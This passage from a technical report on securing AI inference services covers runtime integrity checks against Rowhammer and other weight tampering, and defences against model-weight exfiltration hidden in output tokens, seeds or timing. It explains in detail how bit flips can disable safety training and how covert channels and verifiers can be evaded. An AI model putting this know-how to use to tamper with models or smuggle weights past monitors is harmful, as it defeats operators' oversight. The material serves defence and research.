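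Gong and colleagues disguised a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 as one with 12 layers and a width of 1,024. The disguise didn't change the model's serving time, whereas a real model of the larger size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. Producing a proof for the disguised model took 4.8 times as long as for the small one, so the provider must do the larger model's full proving work whenever someone asks for a proof. The fraud is profitable when audits are rare, but if every answer came with a proof, proving would cost the provider far more than it saved by serving the smaller model.

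Under this attack, customers still get exactly what the committed weights produce, and the provider can't swap models after making the commitment. But a proof that covers a 70-billion-parameter design doesn't establish that a 70-billion-parameter model did the work. The paper's reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy questioned why a provider would bother, since customers mostly judge a model by its answers. Greatly exaggerating a model's size might noticeably affect the quality of its answers, while a slight exaggeration might save the provider little. The attack matters more where prices, quotas or regulations depend on a model's declared size.

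Gong and colleagues discuss several remedies, none of them complete:

- The provider could also prove that its weights aren't all zero. This adds a lot of computation, and an attacker may find non-zero weights that are just as empty.
- An auditor could send unusually hard prompts, or have parts of the model switched off to see whether the answers get worse. This makes cheating riskier without ruling it out.
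- The model could run inside a TEE that covers both processor and GPU. The customer then has to trust the hardware, including its resistance to physical attacks.

The attack works only when the weights are private and nobody outside has a reference copy. An operator with its own approved weights can avoid it by computing the commitment from the files in the signed manifest and accepting only proofs made against that commitment. For a closed model, an auditor who has inspected the weights could compute the commitment the same way and publish it for customers.

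### Choosing a test

| Test | Access the tester needs | Cost | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Ordinary queries and a trusted source of answers; some versions need the weights | Many queries; up to 100 reference answers per prompt | The service resembles the approved model on the prompts tested |
| Token-DiFR at temperature zero | Weights | One pass per answer for the tester | The service matches the reference when it may suspect a test |
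| Token-DiFR with seeds | Weights, sampling method and a seed for each request | One pass per answer for the tester; nothing extra for the provider | The approved model and sampler chose the words, judged over about 1,000 tokens or more |
| Activation fingerprint | Weights and a provider that records activations | One pass per answer for the tester; from under 1 to about 30 bytes per token | The approved model processed the text, whoever wrote it |
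| TensorCommitments | Published weights, a provider that makes commitments and a trusted setup | 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the tester on LLaMA2-13B | The sampled parts of the computation were correct |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A provider that makes proofs and a commitment the tester trusts | From seconds for GPT-2 to many minutes for larger models | The answer follows from the committed weights |

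## Detecting changes to a model while it runs

Remote attestation records what a machine loaded at start-up, but a model service may then run for weeks. During that time the model can change in several ways that leave the start-up evidence untouched:

- A process with administrator rights overwrites the weights in memory.
- Someone swaps an adapter or the prompt template, either through the server's management functions or by editing a file that the server rereads.
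- An attacker alters the serving code, on disk or in the running process.
- Bits flip in memory, either through a hardware fault or through Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours.

The first three require control over the service or its host. Rowhammer requires only permission to run ordinary programs on the same hardware.

### How one bit can ruin a model

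A common 16-bit floating-point format has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits *e* and ten fraction bits *m*. Ordinary values follow the formula

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

A weight of 0.0625 is 2⁻⁴, so its exponent field holds 11 (01011 in binary) and its fraction is zero.

| What flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.06256 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.09375 |
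| All ten fraction bits | 0.12494 |
| Sign bit | −0.0625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.03125 |
| Highest exponent bit | 4,096 |

Flipping all ten fraction bits doesn't quite double the weight, but flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 65,536. When the layer adds the resulting term to thousands of much smaller ones, it dominates the sum. Nearly all trained weights lie between −2 and 2, where this bit is always 0, so the damaging flip is from 0 to 1.

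Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. In this format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.0625 into about 2 × 10³⁷, which can easily overflow. *SBFA* (2025) notes that such flips can produce infinite or invalid values and trigger runtime errors, which reveal the attack. It presents a search method that finds less conspicuous bits, and reports that flipping just one of them can break a large language model. The method also works on models with integer weights, which have no exponent.

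*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks in which flipping 5 to 25 bits disabled a language model's safety training. A broken model would attract attention, but an operator could easily miss this change because customers who ask harmless questions might never notice a difference.

Bits can flip in the KV cache as well as in the weights. The cache holds stored work that a server reuses for prompts with the same opening. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), the damage from a corrupted block grows linearly because nothing checks the block before reuse. If every conversation with the insurer's assistant begins with the same system prompt, one bad block could affect all of them even if the weights are correct. The paper proposes hashing each block when the server caches it and again at every reuse. If the hashes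 differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the weights.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

DRAM, the main type of computer memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to refresh it many times a second. Repeatedly opening one row of cells makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit there can flip before the next refresh. An attacker can use this to change data without having permission to read or write it.

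Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and left its error correction off. They could flip only eight bits in the four memory banks they tested, but these were enough to ruin the accuracy of all five image classifiers they attacked. A single flip in the highest exponent bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent, whereas a flip in a fraction bit left it at 80.24 per cent, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

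In these tests, the attacker and victim took turns using the same GPU, and both used memory-management software that quickly reassigns freed memory to the next program. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode prevents this version of the attack by giving a whole GPU to one virtual machine. NVIDIA's option to partition a GPU's memory between customers also prevents it.

NVIDIA responded by advising customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. ECC stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, it can correct one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and took up 6.5 per cent of the memory.

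That advice held for about a year, until a largely overlapping team published a much stronger attack in August 2026. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four GDDR6 workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that density, several flips sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. The researchers found 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two triple flips, which it can miss or "correct" to another wrong value.

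They then switched ECC on, though only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards didn't offer the option. The attack had two effects:

- **Crashes.** An uncorrectable error occurred about once an hour and stopped every program on the GPU. The researchers estimate that a cloud machine under this attack would be down for about 5.5 hours a day.
- **Takeover of the host.** An ordinary program gained full administrator rights on the computer. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, but gaining access to protected memory then took less than two minutes.

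The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the GPUThor paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

The takeover matters more than any single flipped weight because an attacker with administrator rights can directly rewrite the model, its template and the serving code, unless a TEE protects those components.

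NVIDIA issued new guidance in August, which OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, summarised for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises operators to switch on the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, and to use data-centre products where they need higher assurance. The IOMMU blocks the takeover route that relies on double flips, but Lin and colleagues also found one triple flip that produced no error report and used it to take over the host with the IOMMU on. They planned to release their exploit code on 15 November, so operators should assume that attackers now have it.

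OSG also repeats NVIDIA's advice to watch for memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and row remapping, in which the GPU replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare. This monitoring is worthwhile because it adds almost no overhead. But Lin and colleagues note that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that silent triple bit flips don't trigger remapping. A count that stays flat is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

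### High-bandwidth memory in data centres

The GPUs that serve large models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The GPUHammer tests produced no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and the GPUThor tests produced none on an A30 with HBM2. Several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10, L4 and L40, also showed none.

These results don't show that HBM is immune, because the GPUThor team tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards, with access patterns designed for the older workstation cards. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests on bare HBM2 chips in which bits flipped after about 20,000 activations of a row. The A6000's threshold was about 12,300, so HBM2 was harder to disturb but still vulnerable. HBM3, which the H100 uses, has error correction inside the memory chips. That makes an attack harder, but it hides single flips from anyone testing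 for the weakness. Neither paper reports a test on an H100.

For an operator whose H100s run no outside customers' code, a stolen administrator password is probably a much more urgent concern than Rowhammer. An operator who rents out time on shared GDDR6 cards should treat Rowhammer as a practical threat.

### Detectors tested on small models

Most published detectors were developed when the usual target was an image classifier with at most tens of millions of weights. Their percentages are weak evidence of how they would perform on a model a thousand times larger, but newer systems reuse some of their ideas.

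RADAR (2021) divides a model's weights into groups and stores a checksum for each group. If the checksum is a plain sum, it stays the same when one 8-bit weight rises by 128 and another in the same group falls by 128. Smaller groups make such cancellations rarer but need more storage.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, replaced sums with a short hash of each layer. Starting from a shuffled table *T* of the numbers 0 to 255, the program works through the layer's bytes *x*ᵢ in a secret order and computes

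*h*ᵢ = *T*[*h*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ᵢ]

where ⊕ combines two bytes bit by bit (exclusive or). If one byte changes, the final hash always changes. If two or more change, the later ones can undo the effect of the earlier ones, with a probability of 1 in 256.

To save time, HASHTAG hashes only the layers where a flipped bit would do the most harm, which was one to five layers in the tests. The attack in those tests chose bits only by how much damage they caused. An attacker who knew which layers HASHTAG hashed could look for a slightly less damaging bit in another layer, so the perfect score in the table below doesn't cover that case. The hash must also process a layer's bytes one after another, which suits a small embedded processor but not a GPU.

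Both methods assume that the checking code is intact. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied models compiled into standalone programs and found that, on average, 2.88 per cent of the bits in the program code could each reduce the model to guessing if flipped. In one example, flipping one bit turned an ordinary instruction into an early exit from a function. Any checksum comparison later in that function would be skipped.

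BitShield therefore uses the code's checksum as a key, instead of relying on a yes-or-no comparison alone. The key unscrambles numbers that BitShield needs to check the model's internal behaviour. If the code has changed, the key is wrong and the check produces abnormal values, which set off the alarm.

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) uses a chip's power consumption to check whether a model has changed. Any change to the model's weights slightly alters the current that the chip draws, so a device owner can compare new measurements with a profile recorded before deployment. The owner doesn't need access to the weights or help from the model's maker. However, the tests used a microcontroller that ran one small model at a time, and cloud customers can't measure the power use of a remote server.

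| Detector | Tested on | Result | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, as reported by Javaheripi and Koushanfar | ResNet20 and ResNet18 | Found 97.5% and 96.2% of flipped bits | 5.27% and 1.83% |
| HASHTAG | Six image classifiers | Found every attack, no false alarms | Under 1% |
| BitShield | Three image-classifier designs, with simulated Rowhammer | Stopped 97.51% of attacks | 2.47% |
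| Michscan | Four small models on a microcontroller | Found every change, no false alarms | Uses power readings from five inferences |

BitShield's average combines results for two kinds of attack. It stopped every attack on the program code but only 92.52 per cent of attacks on the weights. When the attacker avoided up to 90 per cent of the bits most likely to trigger detection, about 15 per cent of attacks on the weights succeeded.

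### Known-answer tests for language models

An operator can also detect a change by asking the model a question whose exact answer the operator already knows. Paul and Zuzak describe earlier versions of this method for classifiers, which use inputs close to the border between two categories so that a small change in the weights changes the answer.

LM-Fix adapts this to language models. It runs a fixed prompt of about 200 tokens through the model, generates one token and compares the final layer's raw output with a stored copy. Any difference raises an alarm. The raw output is much more sensitive to damage than the text, because a slightly damaged model may still generate the same token.

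Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the test caught more than 94 per cent of single bit flips and nearly all multiple flips across the models they tested. For a version of Llama 3.2 3B with 8-bit weights, it caught more than 97 per cent of 500,000 random single flips. Running the test after every user's prompt added about 1 to 7.7 per cent to the running time. The missed flips were probably mostly in low-order bits, whose effect can disappear in rounding.

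A hash of the weights would catch all of those flips. LM-Fix's advantage is that it exercises the whole computation, so it can also reveal faults in the processor's cache or arithmetic. It has several practical limits:

- Rounding noise can cause false alarms, as it does in replay tests. The operator should run the test on its own, with the same hardware and software that produced the reference.
- In a model with specialised sub-networks, the test can't reveal a change in one that it never uses. The operator needs enough different prompts to reach all of them.
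- An attacker who controls the serving code can recognise a fixed prompt and return the stored answer. A secret pool of prompts, sent from another machine and mixed with ordinary traffic, makes this harder.

Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that less frequent tests would also be safe, because an earlier GPU attack needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. GPUThor weakens that argument because the attacker can finish its slow stage, the search for vulnerable cells, before touching the target. Even in the GPUHammer tests, 50 attempts on a model took about 30 minutes, or one every 36 seconds.

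Some methods can locate the damage after an alarm. LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the faulty layer, then narrows the search to individual weights. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer from spare data that takes up 1.9 to 5 per cent of the model's memory. *BitFlipScope* (2025) locates the corrupted block of layers, and one of its two modes does so without a clean copy of the model.

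### Scanning all the weights

A repeated hash of the weights gives a clearer guarantee than a known-answer test, and reading the data is surprisingly cheap. Suppose a model takes up 70 GB on an H100 whose memory can deliver 3.35 TB per second. One complete read takes

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.021 seconds

A model that uses all its weights for every token reads them all at each generation step, so scanning the weights once for changes moves about as much data as one extra step.

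| Time between scans | Share of memory bandwidth | Average delay before a scan finds a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.1% | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0.21% | 5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 0.035% | 30 seconds |
| 1 hour | 0.0006% | 30 minutes |

These figures leave out the hashing, which can take far longer than the reading. A single processor core that hashes 1 GB per second would need 70 seconds per scan, so it couldn't complete one every minute. Copying the weights to the main processor over a link of about 64 GB per second would add 1.1 seconds to each scan.

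Hashing the weights on the GPU therefore makes sense. *Sentry* (2025) describes three ways to do this: gathering all the layers into one block of memory before hashing them, copying and hashing one layer at a time, or hashing the layers where they already are. Gathering all the layers needs a lot of spare memory, which is a problem when the model nearly fills the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) implements similar checks for Intel GPUs and emphasizes checking a model as it loads.

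Hashing a model's weights on the GPU uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers' requests. An operator should measure the slowdown under a full load before choosing how often to hash. The operator can also spread the work out by hashing one-sixtieth of the weights each second instead of all of them once a minute.

The operator also needs the right reference value. Servers often split the weights between GPUs or rearrange them for speed, so the bytes in memory don't match the files in the signed manifest. The simplest solution is to hash each GPU's memory right after a verified load and use the result as the reference. If something corrupted the weights during loading, that reference would be wrong too, but it should differ from the references on other servers with the same hardware, software and settings.

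If a service gives ten answers a second and is scanned once a minute, it will send out about 300 answers, on average, between a change and the scan that finds it. As with streamed answers, the insurer could delay any payment until the next scan has passed.

### Changes between scans

A scan can't find a change that someone has already reversed. Suppose an attacker with write access alters the weights for 5 seconds, gets the answer they want and restores the original values. If the scans run once a minute and the attacker doesn't know when, the chance of detection is 5/60, or about 8 per cent. An attacker who knows the schedule can act just after a scan and avoid detection every time.

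The operator should therefore vary the time between scans and the order in which they cover the weights. An attacker who repeats the 5-second change 20 times at unrelated moments then has about an 82 per cent chance of being caught at least once:

1 − (1 − 5/60)²⁰ ≈ 0.82

That gives some protection against someone who attacks repeatedly, but very little against someone who needs to change only one answer. For important decisions, replaying the recorded answer on a trusted copy of the model is a better check, because it examines the answer itself rather than the state of the memory some seconds later.

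### Why the checksum needs a key

Random faults won't conspire to preserve a checksum, but an attacker can choose changes that do. With a plain sum, it is enough to raise one weight and lower another by the same amount. A secret key prevents this kind of planning. One fast method treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret number *k*:

*h* = *w*₁*k* + *w*₂*k*² + … + *w*ₙ*k*ⁿ (mod *p*)

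Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the successive pieces of the weights and *p* is a large prime number. Two different sets of weights can give the same result for at most *n* values of *k*. If the program divides 70 GB into 8-byte pieces, *n* is 8.75 billion. If *p* is about 2¹²⁷, an attacker who doesn't know *k* has a chance of less than 1 in 10²⁸ of making an undetected change. The result *h* must also stay secret, because someone who knows both *h* and the weights may be able to work out *k*.

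An unkeyed SHA-256 hash also makes it infeasible to find changes to the weights that leave the hash the same. But an attacker who alters the weights may also be able to replace the reference hash, as with a published file hash. With a keyed hash, the attacker can't compute a matching reference for the altered weights without the key.

None of this helps if the attacker can read the memory that holds the key. Keeping the key in a separate process is enough against a Rowhammer attacker with no other access. If the attacker is an administrator, the key and the checking program have to be inside a TEE that the administrator can't enter.

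A separate machine can also send the server a new nonce for each scan and ask for a hash of the nonce and weights together. The operator can calculate the correct replies in advance from a trusted copy. A day of scans at one per minute needs 1,440 pairs of nonces and hashes, or about 92 KB at 32 bytes per value. An attacker who fully controls the server could still keep a clean copy of the model elsewhere and hash that instead. A strict time limit makes this harder, because the clean copy needs another 70 GB and would probably have to be stored in slower memory. The monitor should raise an alarm if a reply is late or missing.

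### Code, adapters and templates

A perfect scan of the weights can't reveal a changed system prompt or a modified server that adds a sentence to every answer.

Start-up measurements don't show these changes either, and asking for new attestation evidence doesn't necessarily help, because the hardware may sign a new nonce today but report measurements it took three weeks ago.

Runtime measurement adds later events to the record. Linux has a feature for this, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can hash programs and other files as the system opens them. It writes each hash to a log and uses it to update a protected register:

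new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ new measurement)

Software can add to the register but can't remove an earlier entry or return to an earlier value without a restart. Intel's TDX provides similar registers for confidential virtual machines. A verifier can request a signed copy of the register every hour, recompute its value from the log and check the log for files that the operator hasn't approved. An attacker who loads a malicious program and then takes over the kernel (the core of the operating system) can suppress later entries but can't remove the entry for that program.

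The log covers files, so it misses later changes to the code in memory. Much serving software is written in Python, which lets a running program replace one of its own functions without changing any file. An exploit that exists only in memory adds no new hash to the log either. Operators can reduce this risk by removing debugging tools from the image, blocking new kernel modules, making the file system read-only and restarting servers regularly from the approved image. Restarting removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but it doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in.

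Adapters need to be checked when they load. Some inference servers can add an adapter without restarting. This helps operators with many customers, but it also gives an intruder an easy way to change the model's behaviour. The server should refuse any adapter whose hash isn't in the signed manifest and record the hashes of those it accepts. Hashing a 200 MB adapter takes about 0.2 seconds at 1 GB per second. The regular scan has to include every adapter in memory. If the server merges an adapter into the main weights, the operator also needs a new reference for the merged version, or the next scan will raise a false alarm.

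A prompt template is usually only a few kilobytes, so the server can hash it for every request with negligible computation. The hash should cover the final text, after the server has filled in settings such as the date or the customer's name, with those variable parts removed. Otherwise an attacker could insert an instruction through one of the settings without changing the template file.

### Examining memory after an alarm

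When a check fails, restarting the server removes the altered model but also destroys the best evidence of what happened. If the service can move its traffic to another machine, an investigator should copy the affected server's GPU and main memory before anyone restarts it.

Memory forensics reconstructs programs and data from such copies. Raw GPU memory is a long run of unlabeled numbers, so the investigator first has to find the serving program's records in main memory, which show where each layer begins and how the program stores it. AiP, a forensic method for machine-learning systems, recovers a model this way so that investigators can run it in a laboratory. They can then compare it with the approved version weight by weight and look for an unapproved adapter or an altered template.

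The pattern of changes can help distinguish an accident from an attack, though a single flipped bit is weak evidence of either. If random faults are independent and strike all bits equally often, a fault in a 16-bit weight has a 1 in 16 chance of flipping the highest exponent bit. The chance that five such faults in five different weights would all flip that bit is about 1 in a million. A block of thousands of changed weights suggests that someone could write to memory directly.

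Confidential computing makes it harder to collect evidence from a running model, because the host can't read the memory of a trusted execution environment (TEE). The operator therefore has to build a collection tool into the approved image before any incident. Such a tool is dangerous because its output contains the decrypted weights, customers' prompts and possibly signing keys. It should encrypt everything it collects so that only a key the investigators keep offline can decrypt it, and it should run only after two people have approved the request.

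## Detecting weights hidden in a server's outgoing traffic

An attacker who controls an inference server can copy out the model's weights without changing the model, so every scan of the memory will still pass. The operator can close most of the routes out, since an inference server needs no general internet access, but the server still has to send text to customers all day. An attacker can hide pieces of the weights in that text, and an accomplice posing as a customer can collect them.

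### How long a theft takes

Weights are very large files, which helps the defender. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed exploiting this in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If the operator caps the data that can leave the machines holding the weights, the time needed to steal a model is

*T* = *S* / (*R* × *f*)

where *S* is the size of the weights after the thief has compressed them, *R* is the amount of data that leaves each day and *f* is the share of it that the thief can use.

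*Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB, so a thief who could use all of that traffic would need about a day to send out the weights. These numbers are rough, and a commenter on the post put both a data centre's daily output and a model's size at 1 to 10 TB, which gives a range of 2.4 hours to 10 days.

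A thief who used the whole channel would cut off every customer and be noticed, so a thief is more likely to use spare capacity. Suppose normal traffic is 1 TB a day and the operator sets the limit at 1.3 TB to cope with busy periods. The thief can then take 0.3 TB a day without delaying any answers, and can copy 1 TB of weights in just over three days. The operator can detect this by checking that the bytes leaving the data centre match the answers the gateway has recorded.

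The limit also has to apply to all servers combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each, a theft that could finish before anyone responds.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", among more than 100 security measures for its models. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights out before being detected, even after seriously compromising its systems. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate *T* for its models.

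An operator can set a tighter limit on outgoing data by compressing legitimate answers before they cross the restricted link. In tests on real chatbot conversations, Rinberg and co-workers used a small language model to predict each next token and stored only the information needed to correct its predictions. This reduced the text to 18 per cent of its original size, or 9 per cent with adapters trained on particular topics. If the limit were lowered to match, a theft that would otherwise take one day would take about 5.6 days, or 11 days with the adapters.

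Asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly shrank maths and coding answers to about 3 per cent of their original size, but the customer gets a different text. In a more extreme version, a small model asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions, and only the answers are sent. This method corrected between 7 and 72 per cent of the small model's wrong answers, depending on the test, but Rinberg doesn't consider it ready for production.

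### Why reading the text isn't enough

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes flagging answers with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Weights copied straight into an answer would look like gibberish and score very high. The filter could tolerate many false alarms, because even if the server let through 100 MB of flagged text a day, stealing a 2 TB model would take 20,000 days.

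That calculation only covers text that the filter flags. At many points in a sentence, a model has several reasonable next words, and a thief can encode data by choosing among them. The resulting text is fluent and has ordinary perplexity. If the thief could hide one bit in each token, they would be using about 6 per cent of the roughly 17 bits that a free choice of token can carry. At 1 TB of traffic a day, sending out a 1 TB model would then take about 17 days.

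Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn that implies a limit on how well filters can detect hidden data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for any efficient filter there is a way to hide data that the filter flags hardly more often than honest text, although the hiding may take a lot of computation. The amount of randomness in honest answers limits how much a thief can hide, so the operator gains more from removing that randomness than from inspecting the text more closely.

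This is possible because a verifier who has the random seed knows almost exactly which words the server should have produced, as in the seeded replay tests.

### The exfiltration game

Rinberg and colleagues define the problem as a game between an attacker and a "warden" who watches the traffic:

1. The attacker's insider and outside accomplice agree on a method. They may share a secret key of any length.
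2. The insider receives *n* random bits, which stand for the compressed weights, and the seed for the answer.
3. The insider writes any answer they like.
4. The warden, who also has the seed, accepts the answer or flags it.
5. If the warden accepts it, the accomplice tries to recover the bits. The attacker wins only if every bit is right.

If the warden would accept *N* different answers to a given prompt and seed, an accepted answer can carry at most log₂ *N* bits, or 10 bits when *N* is 1,024. No method can raise the attacker's chance of winning above that of a blind guess by more than (*N* − 1)/2ⁿ.

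This bound holds even if the accomplice knows the seed and can reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. This could realistically happen while there are still weights to steal. The thief may already have a small model from the same company and use that model's answers to smuggle out a larger one, or may have trained a close imitation of the large model on a narrow set of prompts.

The warden is a separate verification server. The gateway records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the model and code versions. The verification server takes a random sample of these records and replays each one on a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, as Token-DiFR does. Because the server doesn't need to keep pace with customer traffic, the operator can give it simple code and isolate it almost completely from other systems.

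A small random sample of answers is enough, as in the search for relayed answers. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 12,460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least 100 of them. A thief who filled 1 per cent of the traffic entirely with weights would need 100 days to take 1 TB, so even a modest daily sample would include some of those answers long before the theft was complete.

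### Scoring each token

The verifier estimates how likely an honest server with the same seed would have been to produce each token, which Rinberg and colleagues call the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. It does not demand an exact match because numerical noise would then cause constant false alarms.

It is easiest to see in servers that sample by laying the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. The seed gives a number *u* in that range, and the server picks the token whose interval contains it. Suppose the insurer's assistant has written "Your claim is", and the candidates for the next token are "covered" (0 to 0.60), "excluded" (0.60 to 0.95) and "pending" (0.95 to 1). Noise on another machine shifts the boundaries slightly. The verifier models this with a narrow bell curve centred on *u* and measures how much of its area lies over each interval. The scores below assume a standard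 deviation of 0.01.

| Token | Score if *u* = 0.59 | Score if *u* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| "covered" | 0.84 | almost 1 |
| "excluded" | 0.16 | almost 0 |
| "pending" | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the verifier accepts two tokens in the first case, and the thief can hide one bit by choosing between them. In the second case it accepts only "covered", so the thief can't hide anything. Servers such as vLLM sample differently, so the verifier instead estimates how likely ordinary noise is to produce the gap that Token-DiFR measures.

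If *A*ₜ is the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position *t*, the whole answer can carry at most

log₂|*A*₁| + log₂|*A*₂| + … + log₂|*A*ₗ|

bits, where *l* is the answer's length in tokens. A higher threshold shrinks the sets but flags more honest tokens.

In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens got the worst possible score, so the researchers added a second check, the token's rank among the model's candidates before any randomness is applied. Most honest tokens ranked in the top 16. A token that fails the likelihood check but ranks near the top is classed as "suspicious", and one that fails both checks as "dangerous". If only the top eight ranks qualify as suspicious, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits of hidden data.

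### What the tests found

Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion. They counted the tokens that the verifier would have accepted at each position and calculated the most that any thief could have hidden, rather than simulating a thief.

For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hidden data amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, which slows a thief down by a factor of more than 200. If the maximum assumes a free choice of each token from Qwen's vocabulary of roughly 150,000, this is less than 0.09 bits per token, or at most about one bit every 12 tokens.

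The paper's false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged as dangerous, should be read as 0.01 per cent, or one token in 10,000. The abstract gives the rate as below 10⁻², which would be 1 per cent, but the introduction gives it as 10⁻² per cent. The results, which appear as plots rather than tables, also measure it in per cent.

If errors are independent, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers contain at least one false flag when the false-positive rate per token is 0.01 per cent, and more than 99 per cent do when it is 1 per cent.

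Even at the lower rate, a single flag is weak evidence of theft. An operator who replays 10,000 answers of 500 tokens a day should expect about 500 false flags daily, so a clear rise in the total is a more useful signal. Rinberg and colleagues found no single best way to add up the flags, because a thief might hide weights in one account's answers, in the first token of many customers' answers, or in everything one GPU produces. An operator can keep separate totals for each account and each GPU.

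The next table shows how long it would take to steal a 1 TB model at 1 TB of traffic a day. The columns for compressed weights matter because compression designed for theft can shrink a language model's weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality.

| Share of the traffic the thief can use | Weights not compressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
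| 0.5% | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |

The 200-day figure therefore assumes that the thief doesn't compress the weights. Two days may still be enough time for a security team that investigates alarms at once, but not for one that reviews them weekly. Compressing the legitimate answers as well doesn't multiply the protection, because lossless compression preserves the chosen tokens and anything hidden in them.

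The bound is pessimistic in some ways, since a real thief would rarely know the model's exact probabilities or use every acceptable token perfectly. But the 0.5 per cent figure comes from ordinary prompts, and an accomplice can choose prompts for which more tokens are acceptable. Rinberg and colleagues consider it an open question how much that would help the thief. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the results only slightly.

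A busy service may also be noisier than a laboratory. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5 per cent of the points in the resulting texts had more than one next token, compared with 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on their own machines. An operator should therefore measure the hidden share on its own servers under normal load.

### Small secrets

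This defence works because weights are large, so it gives little protection to anything small. Rinberg estimates that about 20 colleagues generate 5 GB or so of outgoing model traffic a week, while a private adapter may take up only 10 to 200 MB. A thief could take the adapter in 20 minutes to 7 hours using all of that traffic, or in three days to eight weeks using 0.5 per cent of it.

At 0.09 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key can be hidden in about 3,000 tokens, the length of a few long answers. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the model needs only that key to decrypt it. Inference servers should therefore never hold the keys to backups, and the operator should use a different key for each stored copy.

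### When the assumptions fail

The bound depends on several conditions outside the model.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The verification server is honest | It passes altered answers, and its own copy of the weights becomes a target | Simple code in a TEE, separate administrators, and a link that lets out only verdicts |
| The log matches what customers received | The verifier replays clean answers while altered ones leave | Recording at the gateway, signed hashes of each record, no answer without a matching request |
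| Nobody can predict which answers the verifier will replay | The thief hides data in the others | A random choice on a trusted machine after the answer has left |
| The thief can't influence the seeds | Honest-looking answers carry hidden data | Seeds from a trusted system, with a limit on retries |
| Other channels are closed | The weights leave by another route while every answer passes | Controls on timing, message sizes, backups and developer accounts |

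A thief who controls the seeds can try one after another until the model's genuine answer contains the bits they want to smuggle out. Hiding 10 bits takes about 1,000 attempts, and even a perfect verifier will accept every token. Rinberg and colleagues therefore advise against letting users set seeds. This conflicts with the seeded replay tests described earlier, in which the customer has to choose the seed to stop the provider from trying seeds in the same way. To prevent either side from steering the result alone, a trusted gateway could commit to a secret number in advance, hash it together with the customer's number to make the seed, and reveal the secret number after the answer.

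Timing is the easiest channel to overlook. A compromised server that streams an answer one token at a time can send one bit per token by making each pause either short or long. That is more than ten times as much as the verified text allows. A gateway that releases text at a steady pace removes most of this leakage.

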